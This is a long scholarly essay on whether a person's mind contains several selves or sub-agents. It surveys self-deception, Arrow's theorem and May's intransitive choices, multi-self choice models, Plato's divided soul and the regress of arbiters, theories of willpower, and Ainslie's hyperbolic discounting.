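Pears takes the comparison with two people almost literally. When someone is about to adopt a comforting belief against the evidence, her cautionary belief that doing so would be irrational ought to stop her. Pears supposes that a sub-system, organised like a person, forms around the wish for comfort. It wants the rest of her, the main system, to adopt the comforting belief. It knows that the cautionary belief would get in the way, so it keeps that belief from intervening, which is quite rational from its own point of view.

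The sub-system, as Pears describes it, does well on the tests of agency. It has an aim that the main system lacks and information that the main system doesn't use. It controls which beliefs take effect, although it can't move an arm without the rest of the person. It would presumably stop promoting the irrational belief if that belief stopped being comforting. It does worst on persistence, because it forms around a single wish, and it is unclear how anyone could recognise it again once that wish has gone. But Pears specified these properties to solve a puzzle, much as Fudenberg and Levine specified those of their long-run self. No experiment has identified the sub-system independently of the irrational belief.

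Davidson keeps the division but drops the second agent. He starts by noting that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, as often happens between two people. For example, a gardener who wants his neighbour to visit grows a beautiful flower, and when she sees it she longs to come into the garden. His wish causes her longing but is not her reason for it. Davidson thinks something similar can happen within one person.

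Davidson's example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos knows that the evidence as a whole points to another failure. The thought is painful, so he dwells on what favours him, such as his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner, until he believes that he will pass. His wish to avoid pain causes this belief but is no evidence for it. Carlos normally accepts that he should believe what his total evidence supports, but Davidson describes that principle as temporarily walled off from the rest of Carlos's thinking. The wall is a conceptual aid for describing irrationality coherently, and Davidson does not say that Carlos could find it by looking inwards. The parts on either side of it need not be agents.

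A standard objection to positing a deceiving part is that the part needs a motive. Suppose Carlos had one of Pears's sub-systems. If the prospect of failure hurts the sub-system as much as it hurts Carlos, the sub-system has the same reason to deceive itself, and needs a further sub-system to do the deceiving. If the prospect doesn't hurt it, we need to explain why it cares how the main system feels. Pears could reply that the motive is Carlos's own wish, cut off from his other attitudes. But then Carlos is the one who wants comfort, and adding a second agent who also wants it explains nothing more.

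The motive objection does little damage to Davidson's account, because no part of Carlos's mind sets out to deceive another. But the account explains less as a result. Davidson draws a boundary wherever a mental cause is not a reason for what it causes, so we can locate the boundary only by first finding the irrational belief it is supposed to help us understand. On the three readings set out earlier, Davidson is a realist about the causes and close to the as-if reading about the parts. Pears is much closer to the literal reading, which is why the motive objection counts against him.

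Mele doubts that we need even the wall to explain self-deception. He thinks it is a mistake to model self-deception on one person deceiving another. A wish can make favourable evidence more vivid and unfavourable evidence easier to forget, without anyone intending the result. This account fits the students in the cold water well, but it fits Carlos less well if Davidson is right that Carlos still sees where the evidence points.

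Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, call this view "deflationary" and develop an alternative in which part of the self does manipulate information. They propose that one mechanism selects actions, including what a person tells herself and others, while another interprets those actions and produces matching feelings.

Suppose that staying in the cold water for ten more seconds causes a student 2 units of discomfort, and that certainty about having a healthy heart would be worth 20 units to her. If the interpreting mechanism treats the extra seconds as evidence of a healthy heart, her confidence might rise from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain of 0.3 × 20 = 6 units, which outweighs the discomfort. If it took into account that she stayed in to feel reassured, her confidence would not rise, and she would have endured the discomfort without any gain. The manipulation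 works only because the interpreting mechanism lacks information about her motive.

This model also avoids the motive objection, since the only motive in it is the student's wish to be healthy and comfortable. But neither mechanism is much of an agent. The interpreting mechanism has its own information, or at least its own gap in information, but it has no aims and produces no movement. The selecting mechanism controls the student's arm, but its aims are hers. If experiments support the model, they will also support the subpersonal reading.

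### Two souls and Arrow's theorem

In Goethe's play, Faust complains that two souls dwell in his breast, one clinging to the world and the other striving to leave it. He isn't deceived about either, but each would have him live differently. Steedman and Krause treated this conflict as a voting problem.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had asked in 1951 how a group could combine its members' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the whole group. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, lists the conditions that he imposed on the procedure:

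- the group's ranking is complete and has no cycles;
- the procedure works whatever rankings the members have;
- if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's order of any two options depends only on how the members order those two;
- no member's preferences settle the group's ranking regardless of everybody else's.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these conditions. The proof doesn't depend on the rankings belonging to different people, so Steedman and Krause could apply it to several rankings inside one person. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, reports that Krause calls a person's way of getting from her several rankings to a choice her "character". By Arrow's theorem, every character breaks at least one of the conditions. For example, it may let one ranking override all the others, or it may sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

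In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May looked for such circles by describing three imaginary marriage partners to 62 college students. Bar-Hillel and Margalit reproduce his descriptions in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

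The columns rank the candidates A, B, C for intelligence; B, C, A for looks; and C, A, B for wealth. Suppose a student compares two candidates at a time and chooses the one who ranks higher in more columns. She prefers A to B for intelligence and wealth, B to C for intelligence and looks, and C to A for looks and wealth, so whichever candidate she picks, she would prefer another.

Such a cycle can cost her money. If she would pay a little to exchange any candidate for one she prefers, she can pay to move from B to A, then to C, then back to B. If she drops a candidate as soon as another beats him, her choice depends on the order of comparison. If she compares A with C first, she drops A and then chooses B over C. If she compares A with B first, she drops B and then chooses C over A.

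Seventeen of the 62 students did choose in a cycle, and all 17 chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The other 45 ordered the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. Because the cycles all ran in the same direction, May took them as evidence that these 17 students were applying majority rule to the three attributes. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he concluded more broadly that utility theory can't even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations, because preferences that rest on numerous criteria tend to be circular.

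An informal experiment about imaginary spouses is weak support for that conclusion. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of intransitive choice and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking. Wandering attention can produce the same answers. Suppose that each student answered each question by whichever attribute came to mind, with all three equally likely. She would choose A over B two times in three, and likewise B over C and C over A. The chance of making all three choices is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 18 students in 62. The chance of the reverse cycle is 1/27, or about two students. May found 17 students with the first cycle and none with the reverse.

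Such a student answers each question from one orderly ranking, though not always the same one, and never counts votes. Wandering attention doesn't fit all of May's results, because it would lead only about nine students to rank the candidates by intelligence. Still, the possibility shows that cyclic choices alone are weak evidence of majority rule inside a person, although they are reasonable evidence that the person cares about more than one thing.

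### Is a ranking an agent or a criterion?

May's three columns could also represent the rankings in three consumer guides. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine a buyer who knows nothing about computers and consults several such guides. If three guides rank three models as the columns rank the marriage partners, a buyer who follows the majority gets the same cycle. The guides' rankings have agents behind them, the people who wrote the guides, but the only agent behind the ranking by wealth is the student who cares about money. Arrow's theorem applies to both cases, so we can't use it to decide which of them Faust's souls resemble.

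Philosophers of science have applied the theorem to cases where the "individuals" are obviously not agents. Gaertner describes how Samir Okasha treated each of the historian Thomas Kuhn's five criteria for choosing a scientific theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) as an "individual" with preferences over theories. Engineers have had the same debate about choosing designs. They distinguish a single engineer who weighs several criteria from a team whose members disagree. Maarten Franssen argues that the two problems have the same structure, but no one concludes from this that the lone engineer is a team.

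Voters can vote strategically, but criteria can't. Suppose that three people hold the three rankings of marriage partners and vote by majority, first on A against B and then on the winner against C. If they vote honestly, A beats B and then loses to C. C's win is the worst outcome for the voter who cares about intelligence. If she sees this coming, she can vote for B against A, even though she prefers A. B then beats both A and C, and she gets her second choice instead of her last. The criterion of intelligence can't be adjusted in this way, because it ranks A above B whatever the order of comparison and whether or not A would lose the next round. A ranking therefore fails the test of responsiveness and, like Embrey's decision criteria, has no information or control of its own.

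Faust's souls would pass this test if the worldly soul backed a compromise it disliked to prevent something worse. Goethe could have written such a scene. For an ordinary person with mixed motives, it would be hard to show that one of the motives, rather than the person, had planned the compromise.

Arrow's result is more troubling for agents than for criteria. If one voter always gets her way, the others have a complaint. But looks and wealth are only criteria, so the 21 students who ranked the candidates by intelligence did not wrong them. Gaertner reports that the philosopher Marcel Weber would happily let fruitfulness overrule the other criteria in science. *Plural identities and preference formation* examines an intermediate case, in which a person tries to form one overall preference out of values that reflect her several identities, and finds that under conditions close to Arrow's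 one identity still dictates the result. Someone who is both a believer and a scientist may well resent that, but she can do so without having a second person inside her.

Arrow's theorem also depends on using only the order of the options and ignoring how much better one is than another. This is reasonable for voters, because it is hard to compare the strength of different people's preferences. But a single person can often judge that a small loss in looks is worth a large gain in intelligence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that some of the 45 consistent students made trades of this kind. Okasha also escapes the theorem by adding information about strength, although Jacob Stegenga replies that this information is often unavailable in science. A person who can make these trades looks like Elster's one person with conflicting motives, and someone who can't is still one person, though with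 a harder problem.

### How many selves it takes to explain anything

A defender of multiple selves could reply that we need them to explain some choices. If two rankings together fit what a person does and no single ranking does, it may seem that we have discovered two selves. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) examines how significant such a discovery is.

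They begin with a customer who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it offers steak, chicken and frog's legs. No single ranking explains both choices, since adding frog's legs shouldn't reverse the order of steak and chicken. Two rankings can explain them, with one applying when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they aren't. In general, a set of rankings explains a person's choices if, for every menu, she picks the best item according to at least one of the rankings.

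Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 rankings can explain any choices among N options. Suppose soup is a dish that the customer does not order from the full menu. For every other dish, we can invent a self that ranks that dish first and soup second. When she orders something other than soup, the self that likes it best explains her order. When she orders soup, at least one other dish must be missing from the menu, and the self whose favourite is missing would order soup too.

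With three dishes, there are 24 possible ways of choosing from all the menus of two or more. Only 6 of them fit a single ranking, but two selves, each with its own ranking, can fit all 24. Two souls are therefore enough to account for anything Faust might do with three options. With four dishes, there are 20,736 ways of choosing, of which only 24 fit a single ranking, but three selves can fit them all. Kalai and colleagues also proved that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. They conclude that the more rankings an explanation needs, the less it means.

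The smallest set of selves can also be a poor guide to what a person is doing. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy, needs three selves if there are eight slices and ten if there are a thousand. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on the left-right spectrum needs more than 40 selves if there are 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues think a better explanation might be that she balances two opposed considerations every time. Their method can't represent that balancing because it assigns each choice to a single ranking.

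They also describe two people who each have a moral and a selfish motive. The first does whatever is most moral unless that would hurt her own interests too much, in which case she does what suits her best. It can take two rankings of her options to describe her choices. The second does whatever is most moral unless even the most moral option available achieves too little, in which case she too does what suits her best. Her choices always fit one ranking, with every option that achieves enough at the top in order of morality and the rest below in order of self-interest. Both could say with equal sincerity that two souls dwell in their breast, but counting rankings would give the first two selves and the second only one.

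Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied a broad class of models in which all the selves influence every choice, as Bénabou and Pycia's planner and doer do. They found that unless a researcher limits the number of selves, she typically can't derive any testable prediction, even if she knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine. The working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), reports that with one further assumption about how the preferences combine, five "reasons" are generally enough to account for each "mistake", meaning each departure from consistent choice. Accounting for a person with four mistakes would then take at most 20 reasons.

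These results undermine the inference from a model's fit to the existence of its selves, though they do not show that there is only one self. If a researcher can add selves until the model fits, she learns nothing about the person from the fit, because the model would have fitted anybody. Ambrus and Rozen recommend collecting reliable information about the number of selves. A researcher can count the people in a household, but to count the selves in one person, such as a planner and a doer, she would need evidence other than choices.

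A small number of selves with a simple rule for when each is in charge can meet Dennett's standard for real patterns, because describing a person's choices this way can take fewer bits than listing them. Without a simple rule, the description can be longer than the list. If there are four dishes, listing a customer's choices from every menu of two or more takes about 14 bits. Describing three rankings of the dishes takes nearly 14 bits, and specifying which one governs each of the 11 menus takes about 17 more. Now suppose there are ten dishes and the customer follows one ranking whenever frog's legs are on the menu and another whenever they are not. A full list of her choices takes about 2,290 bits, while two rankings and the name of one dish take about 47.

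By that standard, the two rankings are a real pattern. Calling them two agents is a further step, and the economist Amartya Sen's explanation of such cases makes that step look unnecessary. A customer can learn about a restaurant from its menu. If she thinks only a good restaurant would serve frog's legs, she can order steak where they are on the menu and chicken, as the safer choice, where they are not. She wants a good dinner in both places but has different information about each.

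## Plato's charioteer and the regress of arbiters

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler counted a person's selves by the number of rankings needed to fit her choices. Plato instead argues in Book IV of the *Republic* that a single moment of inner conflict shows that the soul has parts, because one thing can't do opposite things at once.

### The thirsty man who will not drink

Socrates, the dialogue's main speaker, begins with the rule that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, reviews some apparent exceptions that Socrates considers. A man who stands still while waving his hands seems to be both at rest and in motion, but one part of him is at rest and another is moving. A top spinning on one spot is still with respect to its axis but moving with respect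 to its circumference. An archer seems to push and pull the bow at once, but one hand pushes and the other pulls.

Socrates then turns to people who are thirsty but refuse to drink because they have worked out that the drink would harm them. Something in the soul draws them towards the drink and something holds them back. By the rule, these must be two different things, which he names appetite and reason.

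Plato adds a third part, spirit, which is the source of anger and indignation. His evidence is a story about Leontius, who passed some corpses lying near the public executioner and wanted to look at them. Leontius covered his face in disgust, fought with himself, and at last ran up to the bodies and cursed his eyes. His disgust opposed his appetite, so it can't have been part of appetite. Spirit also isn't the same as reason, since small children and animals have spirit without reason.

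In another dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, Plato depicts the three parts as a charioteer and two horses. The charioteer is reason, the obedient white horse is spirit and the unruly black horse is appetite. When they see a beautiful boy, the black horse drags the other two towards him against their will.

The argument is weak where it treats wanting to drink and wanting not to drink as opposites. The two desires can't both be satisfied, but in the sense the rule needs, the opposite of wanting to drink is simply not wanting to. Price thinks Plato could reply that he conceives of a desire as a movement of the soul, so someone with both desires would be moving towards the drink and away from it at once. Anyone who doesn't think of desires as movements has less reason to accept the conclusion.

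The rule could also produce more parts than Plato wanted. Suppose the diner's appetite is drawn to the cake but also averse to feeling overfull. Appetite then both wants and resists the same slice, so the argument that separated it from reason would also divide it in two. In *Agency in Plato's Republic*, Bobonich concedes that he knows of no interpretation that avoids this danger in every case.

Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, distinguishes a persona, which emerges from a person's memories, values and commitments, from the substrate that makes her mental life possible. Even if the argument works, then, the diner could have two personas that conflict over dessert within a single substrate.

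### Whether appetite is an agent

Bobonich reads Plato literally in his 2002 book *Plato's Utopia Recast*. He describes the soul as a compound of three distinct and lasting subjects, each of which has desires and beliefs as we ordinarily suppose a person does. He accepted that this view denies the unity of the person and found it extraordinary, but he thought Plato held it.

In his later article, he argues that appetite can work out means to its ends. Plato calls appetite "money-loving" because money is the easiest way to get food, drink and sex, and loving money for that reason seems to require some grasp of what money is for. Hendrik Lorenz agrees that the parts are subjects but denies that appetite has any such grasp, because Plato also calls it unreasoning. On Lorenz's account, a craving for cigarettes draws on a representation of the whole sequence of going to the shop, buying a packet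 and smoking.

Bobonich asks what such a craving would do if the shop were closed. An appetite that didn't see the walk as a means of getting cigarettes would have no reason to stay at home. It would also have no reason to prefer the corner shop to a cross-country flight that had once led to cigarettes at an airport gift shop. Real cravings are sensitive to means and ends, and former smokers remember making elaborate plans to get cigarettes they had already decided not to smoke.

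The smoker clearly passes the test of responsiveness, but it is less clear whether her appetite does. Bobonich assigns the plan to get to the shop to appetite because reason disapproves of smoking, and assigning the plan to reason as well would split reason in two. But he is assuming the division he means to describe, since a single agent can work out the quickest way to the shop and also disapprove of going.

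The two sides also disagree about whether reason can persuade appetite. Plato criticises the miserly "oligarchic" man for holding down his bad desires by fear instead of persuading them that it is better not to act on them. Bobonich infers that persuasion must be possible, since it would be pointless to blame the man for failing to do the impossible. He has a fairly modest kind of persuasion in mind, in which reason might inform appetite that the bread is spoiled, or that a smaller helping would be healthier, and appetite would adjust what it wants. Wilburn (2014), in *Is Appetite Ever "Persuaded"?*, holds that the passage doesn't imply that persuasion is possible and that appetite isn't open to it.

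Price argues against the literal reading. He finds that the crucial pages of the *Republic* can be read as saying either that a part of the soul is thirsty or that the soul is thirsty with a part of itself. The second description needs only one subject. His main objection is that the charioteer and both horses see the same boy, and each is aware of what the others are doing. Three separate subjects would be more like conjoined triplets, who would need some way of finding out what the others wanted.

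Price considers the defence that bodily mechanisms copy each part's contents into the others. He then asks what anyone would gain by positing several subjects whose states interact exactly as one subject's states would. Much the same difficulty arose for the planner and doer.

Price also notices an oddity in saying that appetite wants to drink. When I want to drink, I want it to be the case that I drink. So if appetite is the subject that wants to drink, it wants itself to drink. But appetite can't drink without the whole person, just as the night self depends on the woman to eat the cake. Price concludes that Plato's parts are "certainly agencies" but that it is more doubtful whether they are agents. His view is close to what this report calls the subpersonal reading.

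### The regress

The charioteer wants to hold the chariot back, so he is a party to the conflict, even though he seems the obvious candidate for an arbiter (whatever decides between conflicting sub-agents). The dessert example can illustrate the general problem.

1. Two sub-agents want incompatible things. One wants the diner to order cake, and the other wants her to keep to her plan.
2. She has one voice and will give one order, so something settles which of them gets its way.
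3. Suppose that the arbiter is an agent with its own aims. It then has a view about what she should order, which makes it a third party to the conflict.
4. Something has to settle whether the arbiter's view prevails over the others. This is step 2 again, with three parties instead of two.
5. If the arbiter is instead the diner herself, the series ends. But then one person with two conflicting wants has decided between them, and dividing her into sub-agents hasn't explained how she did it.

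One reply is that a judge can settle a dispute between neighbours about a fence without wanting the fence. The judge has aims, such as applying the law, but isn't a rival claimant. This is a fair objection to step 3, but it doesn't answer step 4. Neighbours obey a judge because they respect the court or fear the police. A craving doesn't fade just because something has ruled against it, so we still need to explain what makes the ruling take effect.

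Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, raises a related difficulty for what she calls the Combat Model, in which reason and passion are two forces fighting for control of a person. Suppose we add that the person chooses between them. If the person is neither reason nor passion, it is unclear what principle she could use to choose. If she compares their merits, she has already sided with reason, because comparing merits is what reason does, and it is hard to see how she could ever choose passion.

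### Letting the stronger side win

The simplest way to stop the regress is to deny that anyone arbitrates. The stronger pull wins, as in a tug-of-war without a referee. If the cake pulls with a strength of 8 and the plan with a strength of 5, the diner orders cake.

Bobonich thinks Plato's description of the thirsty man suggests that people always act on their strongest desire. Elsewhere in the *Republic*, Plato compares desire to a stream that runs weaker in one channel when part of it flows into another. Someone absorbed in learning would then feel less drawn to food in general. Bobonich points out that this doesn't guarantee what she will do on any given evening, since only the desires in direct competition matter, and her desire for a particular cake could still be stronger than her desire to study.

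Sub-agents could still be real agents under this solution, because agents can pull on a rope. But weights can too, and neither side of the contest needs to know or plan anything. The solution is a bigger threat to the person's own agency. Bobonich worries that she seems to make no choice that affects what she does, and Korsgaard asks how an action would differ from a blush or a spasm if it were only the outcome of forces at work in someone. Bobonich believes that Plato later addressed the worry about choice in the *Laws* by letting the person intervene in the contest. This helps restore her agency, but it also brings back an arbiter.

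Saying that "the stronger side won" can also explain nothing. If the only evidence that the craving was stronger is that the diner ordered cake, the explanation just repeats that she ordered it. It needs some other measure of strength, such as how firmly each desire holds her attention.

Two models already discussed do without a referee in other ways. In the psychiatrist George Ainslie's model, competing interests bargain with one another, and in Fudenberg and Levine's, a long-run self controls a short-run self that merely responds.

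### Parts too simple to need an arbiter

Dennett's answer to the homunculus problem also applies to arbiters. A theorist may posit an inner agent as long as she later "discharges" it by showing how simpler parts do its work.

We might replace the part of the diner that keeps to the plan with four simpler components: one that stores the noon decision, one that registers the dessert trolley, one that compares the two signals, and one that holds back the word "cake". The comparing component might in turn consist of cells that fire only when one input exceeds another. These cells compare things only in the sense that a thermostat does. They don't want anything, so they have no conflicts for an arbiter to settle, and the regress ends.

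Lycan developed this idea by comparing a person to a corporation, whose departments contain smaller departments, which contain smaller ones still. He denied that there is a single level where purposes stop and mechanism begins. On his view, a large department of the diner could have something like aims even though its smallest components have none.

How far this helps Plato depends on whether Lorenz or Bobonich is right about appetite. On Lorenz's account, appetite has desires but no idea of means and ends, so it would be fairly easy to discharge. On Bobonich's account, it can plan a trip to the shop and has some conception of its own good, which leaves much more to explain. Reason is even harder to discharge, because a part that judges what is best for the whole person does the diner's most difficult thinking on its own. Positing such a part merely moves the problem from her to something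 inside her.

This way out therefore turns the sub-agents into working parts, which may be perfectly real without being agents.

### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used people's desires about their own desires to explain which side of a conflict a person is on. The diner wants the cake and wants to keep to her plan, and she also wants the second of these desires to be the one that moves her. This higher-order desire seems suited to be an arbiter because it is about her other desires rather than about dessert. If she then orders the cake, she acts on a desire she would rather not act on.

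Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, describes the regress that follows. We wanted to know which desire is really hers and which merely occurs in her, but the same question arises for the higher-order desire. She may also wish she were the sort of woman who eats cake without fretting about it, and a third-order desire that favoured one of these wishes would also have to be shown to be hers. If she simply declares that one of these desires is hers, she seems to stand outside all of them as an extra self.

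Gary Watson pressed an objection of this kind in 1975. A higher-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop the regress of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson thought this arbitrary, because if she can stop at the second level without further support, it is unclear why she couldn't have stopped at the first. He proposed looking instead at what she values, which comes from her judgement of what is worth doing and may differ from what she most wants. That explains why the plan represents her own standpoint, but not how she could follow it when her craving is stronger.

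Michael Bratman, whose theory Millgram examines in detail, tries to stop the regress without an extra self. He relies on policies, which are plans for whole classes of occasions. Some policies govern how a person deliberates. The diner might have a policy of giving the pleasure of dessert no weight on weekdays. On Bratman's account, such a policy represents her standpoint because it lasts and ties together her decisions from one month to the next. It needs no higher-level endorsement if it supports its own operation and doesn't conflict with her other policies of the same kind.

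But her policies can conflict. Suppose she also has a policy of giving full weight to her friends' pleasure, and tonight is a friend's birthday. Bratman's condition then fails, and his account doesn't identify anything that speaks for her about the cake. Millgram has a different worry. People often need a policy when their values don't settle which one, and a policy they adopt for that reason may feel no more like their own than a rule their department agreed on in a meeting.

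None of these theories includes sub-agents. The desires, values and policies in them belong to one person and, like the rankings inside May's students, have no information of their own and do not plan.

### Reason as an office

Korsgaard finds a better model in the *Republic*, where Plato compares the soul to a city. In his ideal city, rulers make decisions, auxiliaries enforce them, and farmers, craftsmen and traders provide for everyone's needs. She points out that the citizens can act together only because a constitution assigns these tasks. For example, the people ask for roads, the rulers say yes or no, and the auxiliaries carry out the decision.

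A person acts in the same three steps. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. When the trolley arrives, the diner's appetite proposes cake, reason refuses, and spirit keeps her to the refusal while the cake is still on offer. On this model the parts have different jobs, rather than competing for the same one as they do in the Combat Model.

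Korsgaard thinks Plato's emphasis on conflict is a little misleading, because we can tell the parts of the soul apart even when they agree. Someone who is thirsty and sees nothing wrong with the water just drinks it. Even then, Plato writes that the soul nods assent as if answering a question. In his account, appetite has asked and another part of the soul has agreed.

The model also gives an answer to Korsgaard's question about blushes. An action is the diner's own when it comes from her constitution, and so from her as a whole. A president who goes to war without the legislative consent that the constitution requires usurps the legislature's role. Similarly, if the craving gets the cake ordered without reason's consent, a part of the diner has made a decision that wasn't its to make. Korsgaard holds that a bad action comes partly from something working in or on the person, which threatens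 her unity.

Awkwardly, on this view, the worse the diner's lapse, the less it seems to be her act, though it is the kind of act we would want to hold her responsible for. Korsgaard can soften this by treating authorship as a matter of degree, since she describes some actions as more truly a person's own than others. The order would then still be the diner's, but less fully hers than a considered refusal.

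Korsgaard also uses the image of stepping back from one's desires. According to Pendlebury (2025), some critics object that the image makes desires look like alien impulses unconnected to a person's own rational mind, although many of them doubt that she means this.

Her solution keeps Plato's parts but removes their independence. A city's ruler is a person with a life outside the office, whereas the diner's reason does not exist apart from its office. The only plausible holder of that office is the diner. The regress stops at step 5, with one agent, and the constitution describes how that agent decides.

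It leaves open how the decision takes effect. As Korsgaard notes, pleasure, pain and fear sometimes distract us from what we have decided to do. Spirit must then be strong enough to resist them, and the constitution can't ensure that it is.

### Resisting what one most wants

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith (1996) show why resisting temptation is puzzling even for an undivided person. It seems a truism that whenever we try to do something, we want to do it more than anything else we can do. Yet willpower seems to mean trying not to do what we most want to do. The desire to hold back would then have to both be and not be our strongest desire.

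Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, presents the puzzle of willpower as a dilemma about a dieter called Sally and a slice of key lime pie. If her strongest desire is to eat the pie, she will eat it and won't try to resist. If her strongest desire is to stay on her diet, she will do that without needing willpower. The puzzle concerns self-control at the moment of temptation, not precautions such as choosing a restaurant without pie in advance.

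Kennett and Smith illustrate their solution with Frog and Toad, two characters from a children's story who can't stop eating cookies. They can't intentionally resist while their strongest desire is to eat. But they may happen to picture the cookies as lumps of fat curdling in their stomachs, and that thought may weaken the desire. On this account, self-control at the moment of temptation consists of thoughts and feelings that they are disposed to have, perhaps because they trained themselves earlier, and is never intentional.

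Sripada objects that willpower doesn't feel like this, because people tell themselves to hold on and feel the effort of doing so. Mele's solution preserves that effort. In his example, Ian is watching golf on television when he ought to be painting a shed, and he orders himself to get up. Watching golf conflicts with painting the shed but not with talking to himself, so he can give the order while still watching. The command then changes what he most wants.

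That works for someone who has already begun to give in. Sripada thinks people can also resist without giving in at all. His example is Mike, who has been terrified of dogs since one bit him as a child. While Mike is at dinner with his boss, a large Labrador starts pawing at his legs. His strongest desire is to run, but he stays on the sofa for several minutes by sheer effort and never even starts to get up.

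Sripada argues that this is possible only if the mind is divided. He proposes a deliberative system, which weighs a wide range of considerations and judges what to do, and an emotional system, which automatically produces fears, cravings and similar urges. Only the deliberative system can start an act of willpower. An urge may affect whether willpower succeeds, but it isn't a reason for or against using it.

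Suppose the diner's craving for cake has a strength of 8 and her desire to keep to the plan has a strength of 5. In a direct contest, the craving would win. But if her only deliberative motive against using willpower is a dislike of effort, with a strength of 2, the desire to keep to the plan outweighs that dislike and she starts to resist. If her capacity for self-control can block any urge with a strength of up to 10, she orders salad, even though the craving is still her strongest desire.

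A critic may say that the capacity's power belongs to the desire that set it going, so the desire to keep to the plan was the stronger one after all. Sripada compares this to crediting a forklift driver's desire with the power to lift the load. He also imagines that someone slips Sally a pill that weakens only her capacity for self-control. Similarly, if a pill reduced the diner's limit from 10 to 6, she would try just as hard to resist the cake but order it anyway, and it would be odd to say she cared less about her plan.

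The argument depends on how the example is described. Someone who rejects the division can say that Mike's wish to impress his boss was stronger than his fear all along, as his staying put shows. Sripada can answer that a desire's strength also shows in how much it holds a person's attention and affects how they see things, and that by those signs the fear was stronger. But this answer relies on a claim about how to measure desires, which the example alone can't establish.

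*The Willpower Paradox*, an article in a psychology journal, generalises the problem. A coherent theory of self-control must reject one of three assumptions: that people use self-control intentionally, that each person is a unitary agent, or that self-control overrides the strongest current desire. Kennett and Smith reject the first, and Sripada the second. If someone thinks the diner's wish to keep to her plan was strongest throughout, they reject the third. The experience of resisting temptation therefore doesn't by itself prove that the mind is divided.

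Dividing the mind does not always solve the puzzle. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) draws on computational models and neuroscience to describe a mind with several systems, and concludes that on this model nobody can overcome her strongest desire at the moment she has it. In The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, the philosopher Zina Ward remarks that a view of this kind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". Sripada's version at least specifies where the partition lies, so investigators can look for it.

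Sripada's two systems are not much like two agents. The emotional system has its own urges and can act on them alone, as when someone runs from a dog without thinking. But it responds poorly to reasons, since its urges typically persist even after the person has judged that there is no good reason to act on them. The deliberative system responds better, largely because it does the person's reasoning.

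Sripada himself attributes acts of willpower to the whole person. He compares them to a selfish man forgetting his wife's birthday. Only the man's memory failed, but we blame him, not his memory, because the lapse reflects what he cares about. Likewise, the diner's refusal reflects what she cares about, even if only one part of her mind produced it.

The division also leaves some conflicts within a single system. Sripada describes Jack, who knows from experience that he will try to resist a pie and fail, so he decides to eat it and save himself the distress. His reasons for resisting and his wish to avoid a pointless struggle both belong to the deliberative system. No higher system chooses between them, so either the stronger motive wins or Jack simply makes up his mind.

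## Ainslie's competing interests and Don Ross's case that they are real

In the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory, picoeconomics (short for micro-micro-economics), a person's wants, which he calls interests, compete directly, without an arbiter. She does whatever promises the most reward at that moment. The stronger interest therefore wins, but Ainslie has a way to measure strength without knowing which one won. The philosopher and economist Don Ross argues that these interests are real.

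### How waiting can divide a person

Ainslie starts from how the value of a reward falls with delay. If a reward of size A is D days away, its value now is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, so the pattern goes by the name of hyperbolic discounting. Suppose k is 1, and a woman can have either £50 on day 5 or £100 on day 10.

| Day on which she considers the choice | Value of £50 on day 5 | Value of £100 on day 10 |
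|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Day 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Day 3 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Day 5 | 50 | 16.7 |

On day 0 she prefers to wait for the £100. On day 1 she is indifferent, and from then until day 5 she prefers the £50, though she has learned nothing new.

Someone who discounts at a constant rate never changes her mind in this way. If each day of waiting takes a tenth off the value of a reward, the £50 is worth 29.5 on day 0 and the £100 is worth 34.9. On day 5 they are worth 50 and 59, so the larger reward is worth 18 per cent more on both days.

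Ainslie found the same reversal in pigeons. Some of them also learned a response that committed them in advance to the larger, later reward. So a pigeon can apparently restrict its own future choices without the kind of planner in Thaler and Shefrin's model, which looks ahead over a lifetime.

### What an interest is and how interests bargain

Ainslie uses "interest" roughly as a journalist does when writing about the oil interest. An interest is all the mental processes a person has learned because they bring a particular reward, and it is named after that reward. The woman above has an interest in the £50 and another in the £100. Interests stay distinct only if they prevail at different times. A process that always lost would never bring its reward, so she would have no reason to repeat it.

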